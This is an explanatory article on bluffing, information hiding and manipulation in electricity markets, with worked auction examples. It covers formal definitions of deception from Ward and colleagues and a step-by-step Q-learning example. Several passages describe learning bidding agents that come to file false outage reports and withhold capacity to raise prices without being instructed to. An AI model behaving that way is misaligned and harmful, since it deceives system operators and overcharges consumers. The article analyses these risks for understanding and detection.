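# Bluffing, information hiding and manipulation by autonomous agents in electricity and other competitive markets

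## How does an electricity market work, and what do its participants know that others do not?

In a wholesale electricity market, power stations, batteries and other suppliers use auctions and contracts to sell electricity to the companies that resell it to homes and businesses. Sellers know things about their own equipment that the auctioneer and their rivals do not, and they can sometimes earn more by hiding or misstating them. Human traders have always had this incentive. Software now writes a large share of the offers in some of these markets, and if it is built to earn as much as possible, it may also hide or misstate information without being told to mislead anyone.

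### Offers, demand and the price

The grid itself stores almost no electricity, so when somebody switches on a kettle, a generator somewhere has to produce slightly more at that moment. If generation falls short of consumption, the spinning machines in power stations slow down and the frequency of the current drops. A large enough gap causes a blackout. A system operator keeps generation and consumption in balance. In Great Britain, this is the National Energy System Operator (NESO). Its *Electricity markets explained* describes a control room that follows demand second by second, under a licence duty to keep the frequency within 1% of 50 hertz.

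Markets sell electricity in blocks of time, which last an hour, half an hour or, in Australia, five minutes. For each block, sellers offer a quantity and a price. The market operator accepts the offers in order of price, starting with the lowest, until they cover demand. In a uniform-price auction, every accepted seller gets the same price, which is that of the most expensive offer needed to meet demand. The regional markets overseen by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, work this way.

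In an invented market, consumers need 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour, whatever the price. Three firms can supply them. Each has a marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity.

| Firm | Capacity | Marginal cost | Sold, with honest offers | Profit over running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | two units of 30 MW | €20/MWh | 60 MW | €600 |
| B | 50 MW | €30/MWh | 40 MW | €0 |
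| C | 60 MW | €90/MWh | nothing | €0 |

If everyone offers at marginal cost, the operator takes all 60 MW from A and 40 of B's 50 MW. B's offer is the last one needed, so the price is €30. Consumers pay 100 × €30 = €3,000, and A makes 60 × (€30 − €20) = €600. The price would be the same for any demand above 60 MW and up to 110 MW. At 111 MW, the operator would also need C, and C's €90 offer would set the price of every megawatt-hour sold, including A's.

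In theory, paying everyone the same price makes honest offers sensible. Staff of the AEMC, the commission that writes Australia's electricity market rules, set out the usual argument in a 2025 research paper. A plant that offers at the lowest price it would accept still collects the market price when that is higher. Offering at a higher price does not raise what it is paid, and if the market price lands between its true minimum and its inflated offer, the plant loses a profitable sale. The AEMC staff state that this holds only if the plant cannot predict its rivals' offers or fix them by agreement. The plant must also be too small to move the price alone, and firm A, with 60 of the 170 MW in the example, may be large enough to do so.

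Most regions run several such markets for the same hour of delivery. In a day-ahead market, sellers commit themselves financially for each hour of the next day, and a real-time market settles the differences between that schedule and what happened. Britain's balancing mechanism does a related job. Generators and suppliers tell NESO what they would charge to produce more or less in a given half-hour, and NESO buys the changes it needs. Flexibility markets pay the owners of equipment such as batteries, electric cars and heating systems to shift when they take or supply power.

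### Why one market can have many prices

The €30 price assumed that A's and B's electricity could reach every consumer. ISO New England, which operates the grid in the north-eastern United States, explains that if lines had no limits and lost no energy, all its local prices would be equal, because the cheapest spare generator could supply one more megawatt anywhere. Potomac Economics' *How Do Electricity Prices Reflect Transmission Congestion?* explains that when a line reaches its limit, the operator has to run more expensive generators in place of cheaper ones to keep the line from overloading.

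Suppose that the consumers and firm C sit at one end of a line that can carry only 80 MW, with A and B at the other. C must now supply the missing 20 MW. One more megawatt-hour would cost €30 at A and B's end and €90 where the consumers are, so the two places get two prices. Consumers pay €9,000. A and B together receive €2,400 and C receives €1,800, which leaves €4,800 with the operator: the €60 price gap times the 80 MWh that crossed the line. (Australia's operator auctions rights to this kind of surplus, so a firm can own a stake in the price gap as well as in the power stations on either side of it.)

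FERC divides a local price into the cost of the next unit of energy, the cost of energy lost in transmission and the cost of congestion. The number of local prices varies widely between markets. New England has more than 1,000 pricing points, Australia has one price for each of a handful of regions, and Britain has a single national wholesale price. Congestion matters for honesty because a firm with many competitors across the country may have only one or two on its side of a full transmission line. AEMC staff list such bottlenecks among the sources of temporary, regional market power.

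### What each participant knows

A generator's private information, meaning what it knows and other participants do not, begins with its costs. The operator can meter what a plant produces, but it doesn't see what the owner paid for fuel. The AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026), the annual review by Australia's energy regulator, therefore compares the offers of black coal plants with a cost estimated from spot coal prices. This estimated cost averaged about A$64 per MWh in 2025, up from A$34 in 2020. The comparison can show whether offers rose roughly in line with fuel costs, but not the true cost of a particular unit on a particular evening, since a plant with an old coal contract may pay something quite different.

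A generator also knows how much of its capacity can run. The operator can test this by instructing the plant to produce, but it is harder to tell from a control room whether a reported fault is genuine. European rules reduce this advantage by requiring firms to publish inside information. *REMIT Quarterly* (2026), from ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators, covers new guidance on how firms should report overlapping periods when a plant is unavailable. Generators know their own contract positions as well. A firm that has already sold most of its output at a fixed price gains little when the auction price jumps, while a firm that has sold nothing gains on every megawatt-hour, so the two can make the same offer for different reasons. In 2026, for the first time, the Australian regulator used a formal information order to collect contract data for its performance review.

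A battery's costs are harder to check. Tesla (2026), which sells a battery-trading program called Autobidder, points out that a battery burns no fuel and that its marginal cost is an opportunity cost, meaning what the owner gives up by selling now instead of later. An owner who expects €90 this evening is right to turn down €30 at noon. The cost is therefore a forecast. An operator can meter the flows in and out and compare them with the availability the owner declared, but it cannot measure whether the owner really expected €90. Australian rules forbid false or misleading bids, but according to AEMC staff, they let a firm revise its bid based on beliefs it actually holds, even unlikely or unreasonable ones.

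An aggregator is a company that pools many household or business devices and sells their flexibility. It knows how many cars are plugged in, how many heat pumps will respond to a signal and how often customers override it. The buyer can measure the combined response after the event but knows less about what was available beforehand. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) raises the possibility that a large aggregator could shape a local market in ways that the local network company, still using conventional tools, could not fully observe or respond to. This is a future scenario, but the information gap behind it is ordinary.

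A household knows its own plans, such as when it needs the car and whether it meant to run the washing machine tonight anyway. A smart meter records only what the household used, so any payment for using less rests on an estimate, called a baseline, of what it would have used otherwise.

How much of this stays hidden from rivals depends partly on the market's rules. In New York, training slides from the operator, NYISO (2026), describe offers and bids as confidential and local prices as public. Australia's operator publishes far more, including new forecasts and network data every five minutes. AEMC staff report that commercial software can analyse this data so well that a firm can virtually see its competitors' production targets for the rest of the day.

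### Software that learns to bid

A reward-maximising agent is software that chooses actions to get the highest possible numerical score, here usually profit. One way to build such an agent is reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward. Researchers have long applied this method to electricity trading. Reddy and Veloso (2011), in *Learned Behaviors of Multiple Autonomous Agents in Smart Grid Markets*, simulated several brokers that bought power from small producers and sold it to consumers, all learning their strategies at the same time.

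A tutorial for ASSUME, a present-day simulator of electricity markets, builds a learning bidder for a power station step by step. The agent's *observation* is what it receives before each auction: forecasts of the price and of the demand left over after wind and solar, recent prices, and two pieces of private information, the plant's current output and its marginal cost. Its *action* is a number between −1 and 1, which the program multiplies by a maximum price. With a maximum of €100, an action of 0.3 becomes an offer at €30. Once the auction has cleared, the agent gets its *reward*, which in the basic version is simply profit:

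reward = quantity sold × (market price − marginal cost) × hours

For firm A with honest offers, that is 60 × (30 − 20) × 1 = 600. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, in this case a neural network whose internal numbers change during training. Early on, the agent makes largely random offers to see what happens. Later it follows its policy with some random noise added, so that it keeps trying prices it would not otherwise have picked. A second network, the critic, estimates how good the actions were, and these estimates guide changes to the policy. During training the critic has access to all the agents' observations and actions, but each agent bids using only its own observations. This helps with the problem that each agent's environment keeps changing as its rivals learn.

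The tutorial's finished reward subtracts a fraction of the profit that the plant missed on idle capacity, which pushes the agent towards selling. The designers chose to include this penalty, and a firm that cares only about profit could leave it out. Neither version has a term that depends on whether the offer matched the plant's cost, so an honest offer and a misleading one that earn the same money get the same score.

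### What does the bidding today

Automated bidding is already routine in Australia. Each generator sets ten price bands the day before and can then move quantities between them until just before delivery. These revisions are called rebids. The AER counted 73 million of them in 2025, up from 5.4 million in 2020, and attributes the increase to automated bidding. According to the AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026), automated bidding software makes the "vast majority" of rebids from renewable plants and batteries. In Europe, ACER (2026) reports growing use of algorithmic trading in wholesale energy markets.

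AI use looks patchier in Britain. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026) drew on about 80 survey responses and found that AI was used to run, maintain and plan the grid, but that its use was "partial rather than systemic". It also found that autonomous grid operation was neither mature nor common anywhere in the world. The UK government mentions forecasting and electric-car charging as current uses of AI, and treats a grid with an AI agent for every battery and wind farm as a thought experiment.

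Little of this automation is reinforcement learning. Both regulators define the practice in terms of pre-defined instructions, and the simplest bidding programs follow rules such as moving a battery's remaining energy to the top price band when it is nearly empty. More elaborate programs, called optimisers, use a price forecast and a list of limits to calculate the most profitable plan, and recalculate it when the forecast changes. Optimisers do not have to improve with experience, whereas a reinforcement learner changes its own policy according to what past offers earned.

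Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) gives the best public description of a commercial system, the company's own Mosaic software. It says that Mosaic, one of the most widely used systems in Australia, forecasts prices with machine learning and then optimises bids within fixed constraints. Human traders choose the price bands and how much risk to take, and they can override the result. Fluence says reinforcement learning is impractical for batteries because it cannot reliably stay within physical limits like warranty terms. Tesla also describes software that stays within limits set by its owner. Neither company describes a reinforcement learner placing offers in a live market.

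Both were writing to officials who were considering tighter rules, so they had reason to make their products sound tame. Fluence says that a human trader is on shift around the clock behind every unit, but the AEMC staff had heard, anecdotally, of auto-bidders running overnight with no trader there. The objection about physical limits isn't decisive either, since a designer can filter a learned policy's output to block any bid the battery could not honour. The AEMC staff expect bidding algorithms to rely more on machine learning over time. Neoen, a battery owner and a customer of this industry, calls auto-bidding critical to its operations in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), but sees a possible harm to the market if a large enough share of plants relied on the same outside software without proper separation between them.

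The line between optimisers and learners also matters less than Fluence's letter suggests. Fluence lists a "price elasticity assumption" among the settings its customers can adjust, presumably an estimate of how far a unit's own output moves the price. The company says its system offers no tools for manipulating the market, and an owner may want that setting only for a more accurate forecast. But an optimiser that allows for its own effect on the price can calculate, without trial and error, that it may earn more by selling a little less, a practice economists call withholding.

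## What are bluffing, hiding and manipulation, and when do they pay?

Firm A, the largest low-cost seller in the three-firm market, can raise the price without lying, and it can also lie to the operator without changing the price. People call both "gaming the market", but a rule that stops one may not stop the other, so the terms need careful definition.

| Term | Meaning | What firm A might do |
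|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | Asking for more than the least one would accept, and turning down less | Refuse a contract at €25, although its cost is €20 |
| Silence | Keeping private information to oneself | Say nothing about its second unit |
| Misreporting | Stating private information falsely | Report a fault on a unit that works |
| Bluff | An action or message meant to make others overrate or underrate one's position | Buy power in advance, so that rivals think its units are down |
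| Withholding | Keeping capacity off the market (physical) or offering it well above marginal cost (economic) in order to raise the price | Shut one unit, or offer it at €89 |
| Manipulation | Moving a price, a payment or someone else's behaviour by giving a false picture of supply, demand or intent | Report the false fault so that the price goes up |

One act can fall under several of these terms. If A reports a fault that does not exist so that the price will rise, it misreports, withholds and manipulates at once. An €89 offer for a unit that costs €20 to run is withholding, but it gives no false picture, since A really will sell at €89. (Some regulators treat such offers as manipulation all the same.)

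Hard bargaining is difficult to distinguish from withholding because both mean asking for more than cost, but the extra money comes from different sales. When A refuses a contract at €25, it hopes to get more for that same electricity, and it loses a sale if the buyer walks away. When A withholds a unit, the extra money comes from the electricity it still sells, so A can gain even if the withheld unit earns nothing. A rough check is therefore whether the idle unit would have made a profit at the price the market reached. If a unit costs €20 to run and stands idle at a price of €90, its running cost doesn't explain why, but there may be a reason other than withholding. A battery, for example, may be waiting for a better price in the evening.

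### Deception without a mind

Whether software can deceive anyone depends on the definition of deception. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) starts from the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, under which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Nobody can directly observe a bidding program's beliefs or intentions, so the paper defines both in terms of behaviour.

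An agent *believes* a statement, on their account, if it acts as it would if it knew the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement to be false. An agent *intends* an effect if that effect was the reason for its choice, so that it would have chosen something else had the effect been certain anyway. One agent then deceives another about a statement when three conditions hold:

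1. it intends to bring about the other's decision;
2. the other believes the statement, and the statement is false;
3. it does not believe the statement itself.

They illustrate this with a small war game. An army is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It can defend or retreat, and an enemy then decides whether to attack. The army gets two points if the enemy doesn't attack, and another point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The enemy gets a point for attacking a weak army or sparing a strong one.

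A weak army that retreats reveals its weakness, so the enemy attacks and the army scores one. If it defends instead, the enemy stays away, because nine in ten armies that defend really are strong, and the weak army scores two. The enemy then has a false belief, because it acts as it would if it knew the army was strong, and it would have attacked if it had known the army was weak. The army defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it doesn't believe that it is strong. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the same test to intention. If the enemy were never going to attack, the army would choose the honest policy and retreat when weak. The paper also describes training agents to avoid this behaviour.

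These conditions exclude honest mistakes and garbled messages. A submarine that sends the true location of a minefield over a noisy channel does not deceive a crew that misreads the message, and a tennis umpire who wrongly believes that a ball was in does not deceive the player. Likewise, a power plant's owner deceives no one if its data feed is garbled or if it trusts a faulty sensor.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed test of intention, which also separates aims from side effects. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if something else were going to destroy it. By the same reasoning,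 a firm that withholds capacity intends the high price but not its customers' hardship, which does not affect its choice. This is a narrow sense of intention, and the paper also notes a wider one, "indirect intent", which includes side effects that are almost certain.

For trained systems, Ward and colleagues offer two versions of the test. The subjective version uses the agent's own model of the world and its goal, which an observer usually can't access. The behavioural version depends only on whether the agent changes what it does when somebody fixes the outcome in advance. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions give the same result if the agent always finds the best policy for its changed circumstances and changes policy only when it gains by doing so.

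They apply the behavioural test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had only seen the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in front of it, it ran past towards the end, so it had not been running there to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route. The two agents would have behaved the same way in the original levels. Similarly, two bidding programs could make identical offers for months, one because its fuel is expensive and the other because high offers raise the price, and we could tell them apart only if circumstances changed.

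### Four test cases

Suppose everyone can see A's €89 offer. The operator sorts the offers by price and uses the second unit only after the cheaper ones, as it would even if it knew A's true cost. The operator has no false belief, so A has not deceived it. Keeping costs secret changes little as long as nobody reads an offer as a statement of cost. But where rules require sellers to offer at cost, an €89 offer amounts to a false claim that the unit is expensive to run.

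A false outage report meets all the conditions. The operator calls on C, as it would if the fault were real. If it knew the truth, it would order the unit to run, assuming it has the power to do so. A does not act as though the unit were broken, since it orders no repairs. And A made the report to influence the operator's decision. If the price were going to be €90 whatever A reported, A would rather run both units and earn 60 × €70 = €4,200 than run one and earn €2,100.

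If A leaves its second unit out of the auction without mentioning it, whether this misleads anyone depends on what others take silence to mean. Where firms must report all available capacity, silence implies that there is no more, and the operator may well act on that. Where they have no such duty, a sensible buyer knows that A gains by hiding capacity and can assume that the unreported unit works. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate family of models for this situation, in which agents "can withhold information but not lie". In these models, silence misleads only those who don't consider why the other side is silent.

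The last case is a learner that doesn't model anyone's beliefs. Such a program might store nothing about the operator, only its average profit from offering both of A's units and its average profit from reporting a fault on one of them. It usually picks the action with the higher average and occasionally tries the other. If the rivals offer honestly, the averages settle near €600 and €2,100, and the program reports a fault almost every hour.

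The operator has a false belief, and the program doesn't "believe" in the fault, because its report does not depend on whether the unit works. Whether the remaining condition, intention, is met depends on what counts as the agent. Suppose the price were fixed at €90 regardless of A's reports. A program that was still learning would find that offering both units now earns €4,200 and would stop reporting faults, so by the behavioural test its report was a means to an end. If the owner had switched off learning before deploying the program, it would keep reporting faults, and by the same test it intends nothing. Yet the operator receives the same false report from both programs, and the frozen one reports faults only because false reports were profitable during its training. It seems more sensible to apply the test to the program together with the training that produced it.

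### What a behavioural definition gains and loses

Engineers can test these definitions without settling whether software has a mind. They can copy the bidding program, change the market around it and see how it behaves. But Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions. They also treat belief as all or nothing, although an operator may think a reported fault is 70% likely to be real and arrange some extra backup.

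The change a tester makes can also give the program other information. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive into English, which it did. When the prompt added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, the model refused. A naive reading is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it stopped once the user already knew, but the added sentence also named the explosive. The model may not have recognised the instructions before, or it may have recognised them and weighed helpfulness against harm differently once the prompt named the explosive. Ward and colleagues leave both explanations open. A tester who tells a bidding program that tonight's price will be €90 has the same problem, because the price also indicates how scarce power will be.

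An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), defines an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs or intentions. Roughly, one agent has an incentive to deceive another if it gains influence over the other's decision only by what it conveys or conceals about a fact, and the other would decide differently if it could see that fact directly. This covers false reports and lies of omission. It also covers keeping others from information that the agent doesn't have itself, such as when a firm avoids testing a unit so that nobody can find out whether it runs. The definition applies to the two-number learner without any changes.

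This definition is so broad that ordinary discretion starts to look like deception. A buyer who could see that A would accept €21 would not offer €25, so A's silence about its costs changes the buyer's decision. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they set a high standard for truthfulness and suggest that it may suit safety-critical settings. The standard seems right for outage reports to a system operator, but most commercial negotiations would fail it.

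An honest agent can also harm others. The same paper proves that a truthful signal leaves its receiver as well off as possible, provided that the sender's choice affects the receiver in no other way. An electricity auction doesn't meet that condition, because A's offer can set the price that the buyer pays. A could still charge €89 even if it published its costs, its contracts and the state of both units every hour.

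### Why the best poker player bluffs

Misleading someone can work even if they aren't naive. In poker, for example, a bluff can make money against an opponent who knows exactly how often to expect one. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), the mathematician Harold Kuhn cut the game down to three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and solved it completely.

Two players each put one chip in the pot and draw a card. The first player either bets another chip or passes. If the first player passes, the second has the same choice. A player who faces a bet either calls, by matching it, or folds and loses the chip already in the pot. If both pass, or one calls, the higher card wins.

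Say the first player holds the 2 and has passed, and the second player now bets. The second player has the 1 or the 3, and before the bet both were equally likely. Folding costs the first player one chip. Calling wins two chips against the 1 and loses two against the 3. If the second player always bets with the 3 and bets with the 1 a fraction *b* of the time, then calling yields, on average,

2 × *b*/(1 + *b*) − 2 × 1/(1 + *b*) = −2(1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*)

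If the second player never bluffs, *b* is 0 and a call loses two chips, so the first player always folds and the 3 never wins more than the chip already in the pot. If the second player always bluffs, *b* is 1 and calling breaks even, so the first player always calls. At *b* = 1/3, calling and folding both lose exactly one chip on average, so the first player cannot exploit the bluffs. The second player's only optimal policy is to bet the worst card a third of the time and, when the first player bets, to call with the 2 a third of the time.

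Played this way, the game is worth 1/18 of a chip per hand to the second player. Kuhn's payoff table also shows that if the second player never bluffs by betting with the 1 but otherwise plays as well as possible, an opponent who knows this can win 1/18 of a chip per hand instead. Bluffs earn chips partly by winning pots and partly by making the opponent call more often when the second player bets a good hand.

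The first player has more freedom and may bet the 1 anywhere from never to a third of the time, but it must then bet the 3 three times as often. A first player who never bluffs with the 1 must therefore always pass with the 3 at first, pretending to be weak and waiting for the other player to bet. Kuhn calls this underbidding.

The size of the bet also matters. If the first player always passes, a second player who bluffs with the 1 is equally likely to face the 2 or the 3. If an opponent with the 2 folds, the bluffer wins the opponent's opening chip instead of losing its own, a difference of two chips. If an opponent with the 3 calls, the bluffer loses the extra bet. So when the bet is worth two or more opening chips, the bluff cannot make money even if the opponent always folds the 2, and Kuhn's solution contains no bluffing. With smaller bets, the solution always includes some bluffing.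 When the bet is half an opening chip, the second player should still bluff a fifth of the time.

Poker also shows where the definition of deception is hard to apply. In Kuhn's solution, a second player that bets has a 25% chance of holding the 1. A first player that knows the solution believes exactly this, so in terms of probability it has no false belief. Yet when it folds the 2 to a bluff, it acts as it would if it knew the second player held the 3, which is the behavioural sign of a false belief.

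Outage reports resemble bets in poker because power stations really do break down, and the real faults make false reports believable, just as bets with a 3 make bets with a 1 believable. If the operator never checks, it invites false reports, but checking every report wastes money on genuine faults. Unlike poker players, electricity consumers haven't agreed to a game in which everybody bluffs. Their losses also aren't fully matched by someone else's gains, as they would be in poker.

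### The arithmetic of withholding

In the three-firm market, demand is 100 MW, and producing a megawatt-hour costs A €20, B €30 and C €90. Suppose B and C offer at cost. A can offer honestly, shut down one unit, or keep that unit running but offer its output at €89, just below C's offer.

| | A offers honestly | A shuts one unit | A offers one unit at €89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per MWh | €30 | €90 | €89 |
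| A sells | 60 MW | 30 MW | 50 MW |
| B sells | 40 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| C sells | nothing | 20 MW | nothing |
| A's profit | €600 | €2,100 | €3,450 |
| B's profit | €0 | €3,000 | €2,950 |
| Consumers pay | €3,000 | €9,000 | €8,900 |
| Cost of production | €2,400 | €3,900 | €2,500 |

Shutting the unit costs A the €10 profit it would have made on each of 30 MWh, or €300. But A gets €60 more for each of the 30 MWh it still sells, or €1,800, so its profit rises by €1,500. Consumers pay €6,000 more, of which A gets €1,500 and B gets €3,000. The remaining €1,500 is wasted on the more expensive fuel that B and C burn to replace electricity A could have made for €20 per MWh.

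The €89 offer is better for A than the shutdown because it gives up only 10 MWh of sales. It also wastes much less, raising production costs by only €100, because A's cheap unit still produces most of its output. Consumers, however, pay only €100 less than they would under the shutdown. A regulator looking for idle power stations would therefore find a smaller problem, even though bills are nearly as high.

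B gains a lot when A raises the price, but it could also raise the price itself. If A offers at cost and B asks €89, B sells 40 MW for a profit of €2,360, and A sells all 60 MW for a profit of €4,140. Each firm would prefer the other to raise the price. If every firm offers at cost, the result is not a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own, because either A or B can gain by asking for more. If firms make offers in whole euros, one equilibrium is for A to ask €89 while B offers at cost, and another is the reverse. The price is €89 in both, and the firms don't need to make an agreement or lie to reach it.

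Withholding pays only if the next seller is expensive enough. A earns €600 by offering honestly, so shutting a unit pays only if it raises the price above €40, where A's remaining 30 MW of sales would earn the same €600 (30 × (€40 − €20)). If A instead offers just below C's price, it still sells 50 MW and gains if the price is above €32. If C's costs were €31, A could not do better than offering honestly.

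A also has to guess demand. If demand turns out to be 75 MW, the unit offered at €89 isn't needed, the price stays at €30, and A earns €300 instead of €600. The high offer gains €2,850 in a tight hour and loses €300 in a slack one. If those were the only possibilities, it would raise A's expected earnings whenever the chance of a tight hour was above about one in ten.

### Pivotal suppliers

A supplier is pivotal if the operator cannot meet demand without its capacity. When demand is 100 MW, A is not pivotal, because B and C can supply 110 MW between them. A can still triple the price, because the capacity that would replace it costs €90. A report for California's grid operator, CAISO, criticizes tests that look only for pivotal suppliers because they can make part of the grid look more competitive than it is. Spare capacity that is too expensive to be worth running does little to restrain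 other sellers.

Monitors still rely on such tests because capacity is easier to measure than costs. CAISO (2020) describes two common measures, the pivotal supplier test and the residual supply index. The index divides everyone else's capacity by demand, and a firm is pivotal if the result is below 1. A's index is 110/100, or 1.1, so A is not pivotal.

At 120 MW of demand, the index falls to 0.92 for both A and C. A and B can supply only 110 MW, so the operator has to buy the last 10 MW from C at whatever price C asks, up to any limit in the rules. With a limit of €1,000, C could ask €1,000 instead of €90 without losing any sales. It would make a profit of €9,100 instead of nothing, and consumers would pay €120,000 for the hour instead of €10,800.

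A is just as pivotal as C, but it has less reason to use its position this way. With honest offers at this level of demand, A sells all 60 MW at €90 and earns €4,200. To push the price above C's offer, A would have to let C sell all its capacity first and sell only the last 10 MW itself. That would earn A more than €4,200 only if the price exceeded €440. A pivotal firm has power over the price, but its gain from using that power depends on how many sales it has to give up.

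Five companies own about 56% of Germany's conventional generating capacity, according to *Marktmacht in der Energiekrise* (2026), a study from the ifo economic research institute. *Marktmacht am Strommarkt* (Cezanne, Wissler and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question by members of the left-wing party Die Linke, summarises the German cartel office's latest findings that at certain times the country cannot meet its demand without the generating companies RWE and LEAG. Under some conditions, these times are fairly predictable at least 24 hours ahead, which would remove much of the guesswork from the calculations above.

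Cezanne and colleagues describe two ways an owner could exploit this. The owner could take cheaper plants offline for unscheduled maintenance, so that more expensive ones have to run, or raise the offers of plants the country cannot do without. These correspond to A's shutdown and its €89 offer. The question is about what firms could do and is not evidence that RWE or LEAG did it. However, ifo Institut's *Stromkonzerne nutzten ihre Marktmacht in Gaspreiskrise* (2026) argues that the largest generators did use their market power in the crisis of 2021 and 2022.

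### When costless messages can be believed

An offer is a commitment. If A asks €89 and the operator accepts, A has to deliver at that price. But participants also send messages that bind them to nothing, such as forecasts, statements of intent and informal estimates of what they could supply. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much such a message can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and the two want somewhat different things. (The theorem on which their answer rests is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, had to repair the original proof.)

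Suppose an aggregator can cut its customers' demand tonight by some amount between 0 and 100 MW. Only the aggregator knows the amount, and the operator considers every value in that range equally likely. The operator wants to count on the true figure. The aggregator gets some benefit from looking useful, so it would like the operator to count on 10 MW more than that. Each dislikes large misses from its preferred figure much more than small ones, in either direction. Nobody checks what the aggregator tells the operator or punishes a false message.

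The operator has no reliable way to interpret exact figures, because the aggregator always has a reason to exaggerate a little more than the operator expects. If the operator believed the figures, an aggregator with 50 MW would report 60. If the operator expected this and subtracted 10, the aggregator would report 70, and so on.

A vague message can remain credible. Suppose "low" means less than 30 MW and "high" means 30 MW or more. The operator counts on the middle of each range, which is 15 MW for "low" and 65 MW for "high". An aggregator with 29 MW would like the operator to count on 39 MW. It truthfully says "low", because 15 is 24 MW away from 39 and 65 is 26 MW away. An aggregator with 31 MW wants the operator to count on 41 MW, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully says "high". The coarse ranges keep the message honest because the aggregator can't exaggerate by a little, only by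 50 MW, which is more than it wants.

Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of such a game, the sender in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the sender can reveal in the most informative equilibrium. In this example, the aggregator can distinguish at most two ranges when the gap is 10 MW, three when it is 5 MW, and seven when it is 1 MW. At 25 MW or more, the operator learns nothing from the aggregator's report and does best to ignore it. The ranges are narrower at the bottom of the scale than at the top, because an aggregator that wants to look useful is easier to believe when it admits to having little.

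The aggregator suffers from this too. With the two-range message, the operator's estimate typically misses the true figure by about 18 MW, compared with 29 MW if the operator ignored all messages. The estimate also misses the figure the aggregator would have liked by about 20 MW. If the aggregator could commit to reporting exact figures truthfully, the estimate would always be 10 MW from what it wanted. On average, the aggregator would therefore do better under a rule that made it tell the truth, but without one, it has a reason to exaggerate once it knows tonight's figure.

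## How does a learning agent come to withhold capacity without being told to?

Suppose firm A hands its bidding over to a very simple learning program, like the one that learned to report false faults. Each hour, the program can offer both units at cost, shut one of them, or offer one of them at €89. For each option it stores a single number, Q, which is its current estimate of the profit from that option. After every auction, it updates the Q of the option it has just used:

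Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the profit A made in that hour, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards r. If α is 0.5, the estimate moves halfway. The program usually picks the option with the highest Q and sometimes picks one at random.

In the table, demand is 100 MW, B and C offer at cost, and every estimate starts at zero.

| Hour | What the program does | Profit | Q, both at cost | Q, one unit shut | Q, one unit at €89 |
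|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers both at cost (first choice) | €600 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | offers both at cost (highest Q) | €600 | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | shuts one unit (random) | €2,100 | 450 | 1,050 | 0 |
| 4 | shuts one unit (highest Q) | €2,100 | 450 | 1,575 | 0 |
| 5 | shuts one unit (highest Q) | €2,100 | 450 | 1,838 | 0 |
| 6 | offers one unit at €89 (random) | €3,450 | 450 | 1,838 | 1,725 |
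| 7 | shuts one unit (highest Q) | €2,100 | 450 | 1,969 | 1,725 |
| 8 | offers one unit at €89 (random) | €3,450 | 450 | 1,969 | 2,588 |
| 9 | offers one unit at €89 (highest Q) | €3,450 | 450 | 1,969 | 3,019 |

After hour 6, the program goes back to shutting a unit, although the €89 offer had just earned much more, because its estimate for that offer had risen only halfway from zero to the amount earned. The second random try raises the estimate enough to correct this. The program then offers at €89 in almost every hour, and its estimate for that option approaches €3,450. Random tries would normally be rarer than they are here. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a random pick in one hour out of ten, a program that had settled on shutting a unit would need nine tries of the €89 offer to switch, which would take about 270 hours on average, or eleven days.

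The program receives only the total profit and never compares the lost sales with the higher price. Its options could just as well be labelled 1, 2 and 3. If C's costs were only €31, withholding would not increase profit, and the same program would settle on honest offers. People did make one important choice when they included withholding among the options.

The program can also learn when to withhold. Withholding loses A money when demand is only 75 MW. If the program has a demand forecast and keeps a separate set of estimates for each level of demand, it will learn to offer at €89 when demand is 100 MW and at cost when demand is 75 MW. It has learned only six numbers, though an outsider might think the firm has a shrewd sense of when buyers have no alternative.

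Some choices also affect later hours. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) describes Q-learning, the standard way to handle this. The program takes the profit it has just made and adds the highest Q available in its new situation, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. A program that controls a battery can then learn to wait for the evening price. Waiting may help consumers, since it moves energy to an hour when it is scarcer, but it comes from the same kind of update as A's withholding.

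### From a table to a neural network

A table of estimates soon becomes too large. Six observations with ten possible levels each give a million situations, and each situation needs its own estimate for every possible offer. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks, which can estimate the profit from an offer the agent has never tried by using the results of similar offers.

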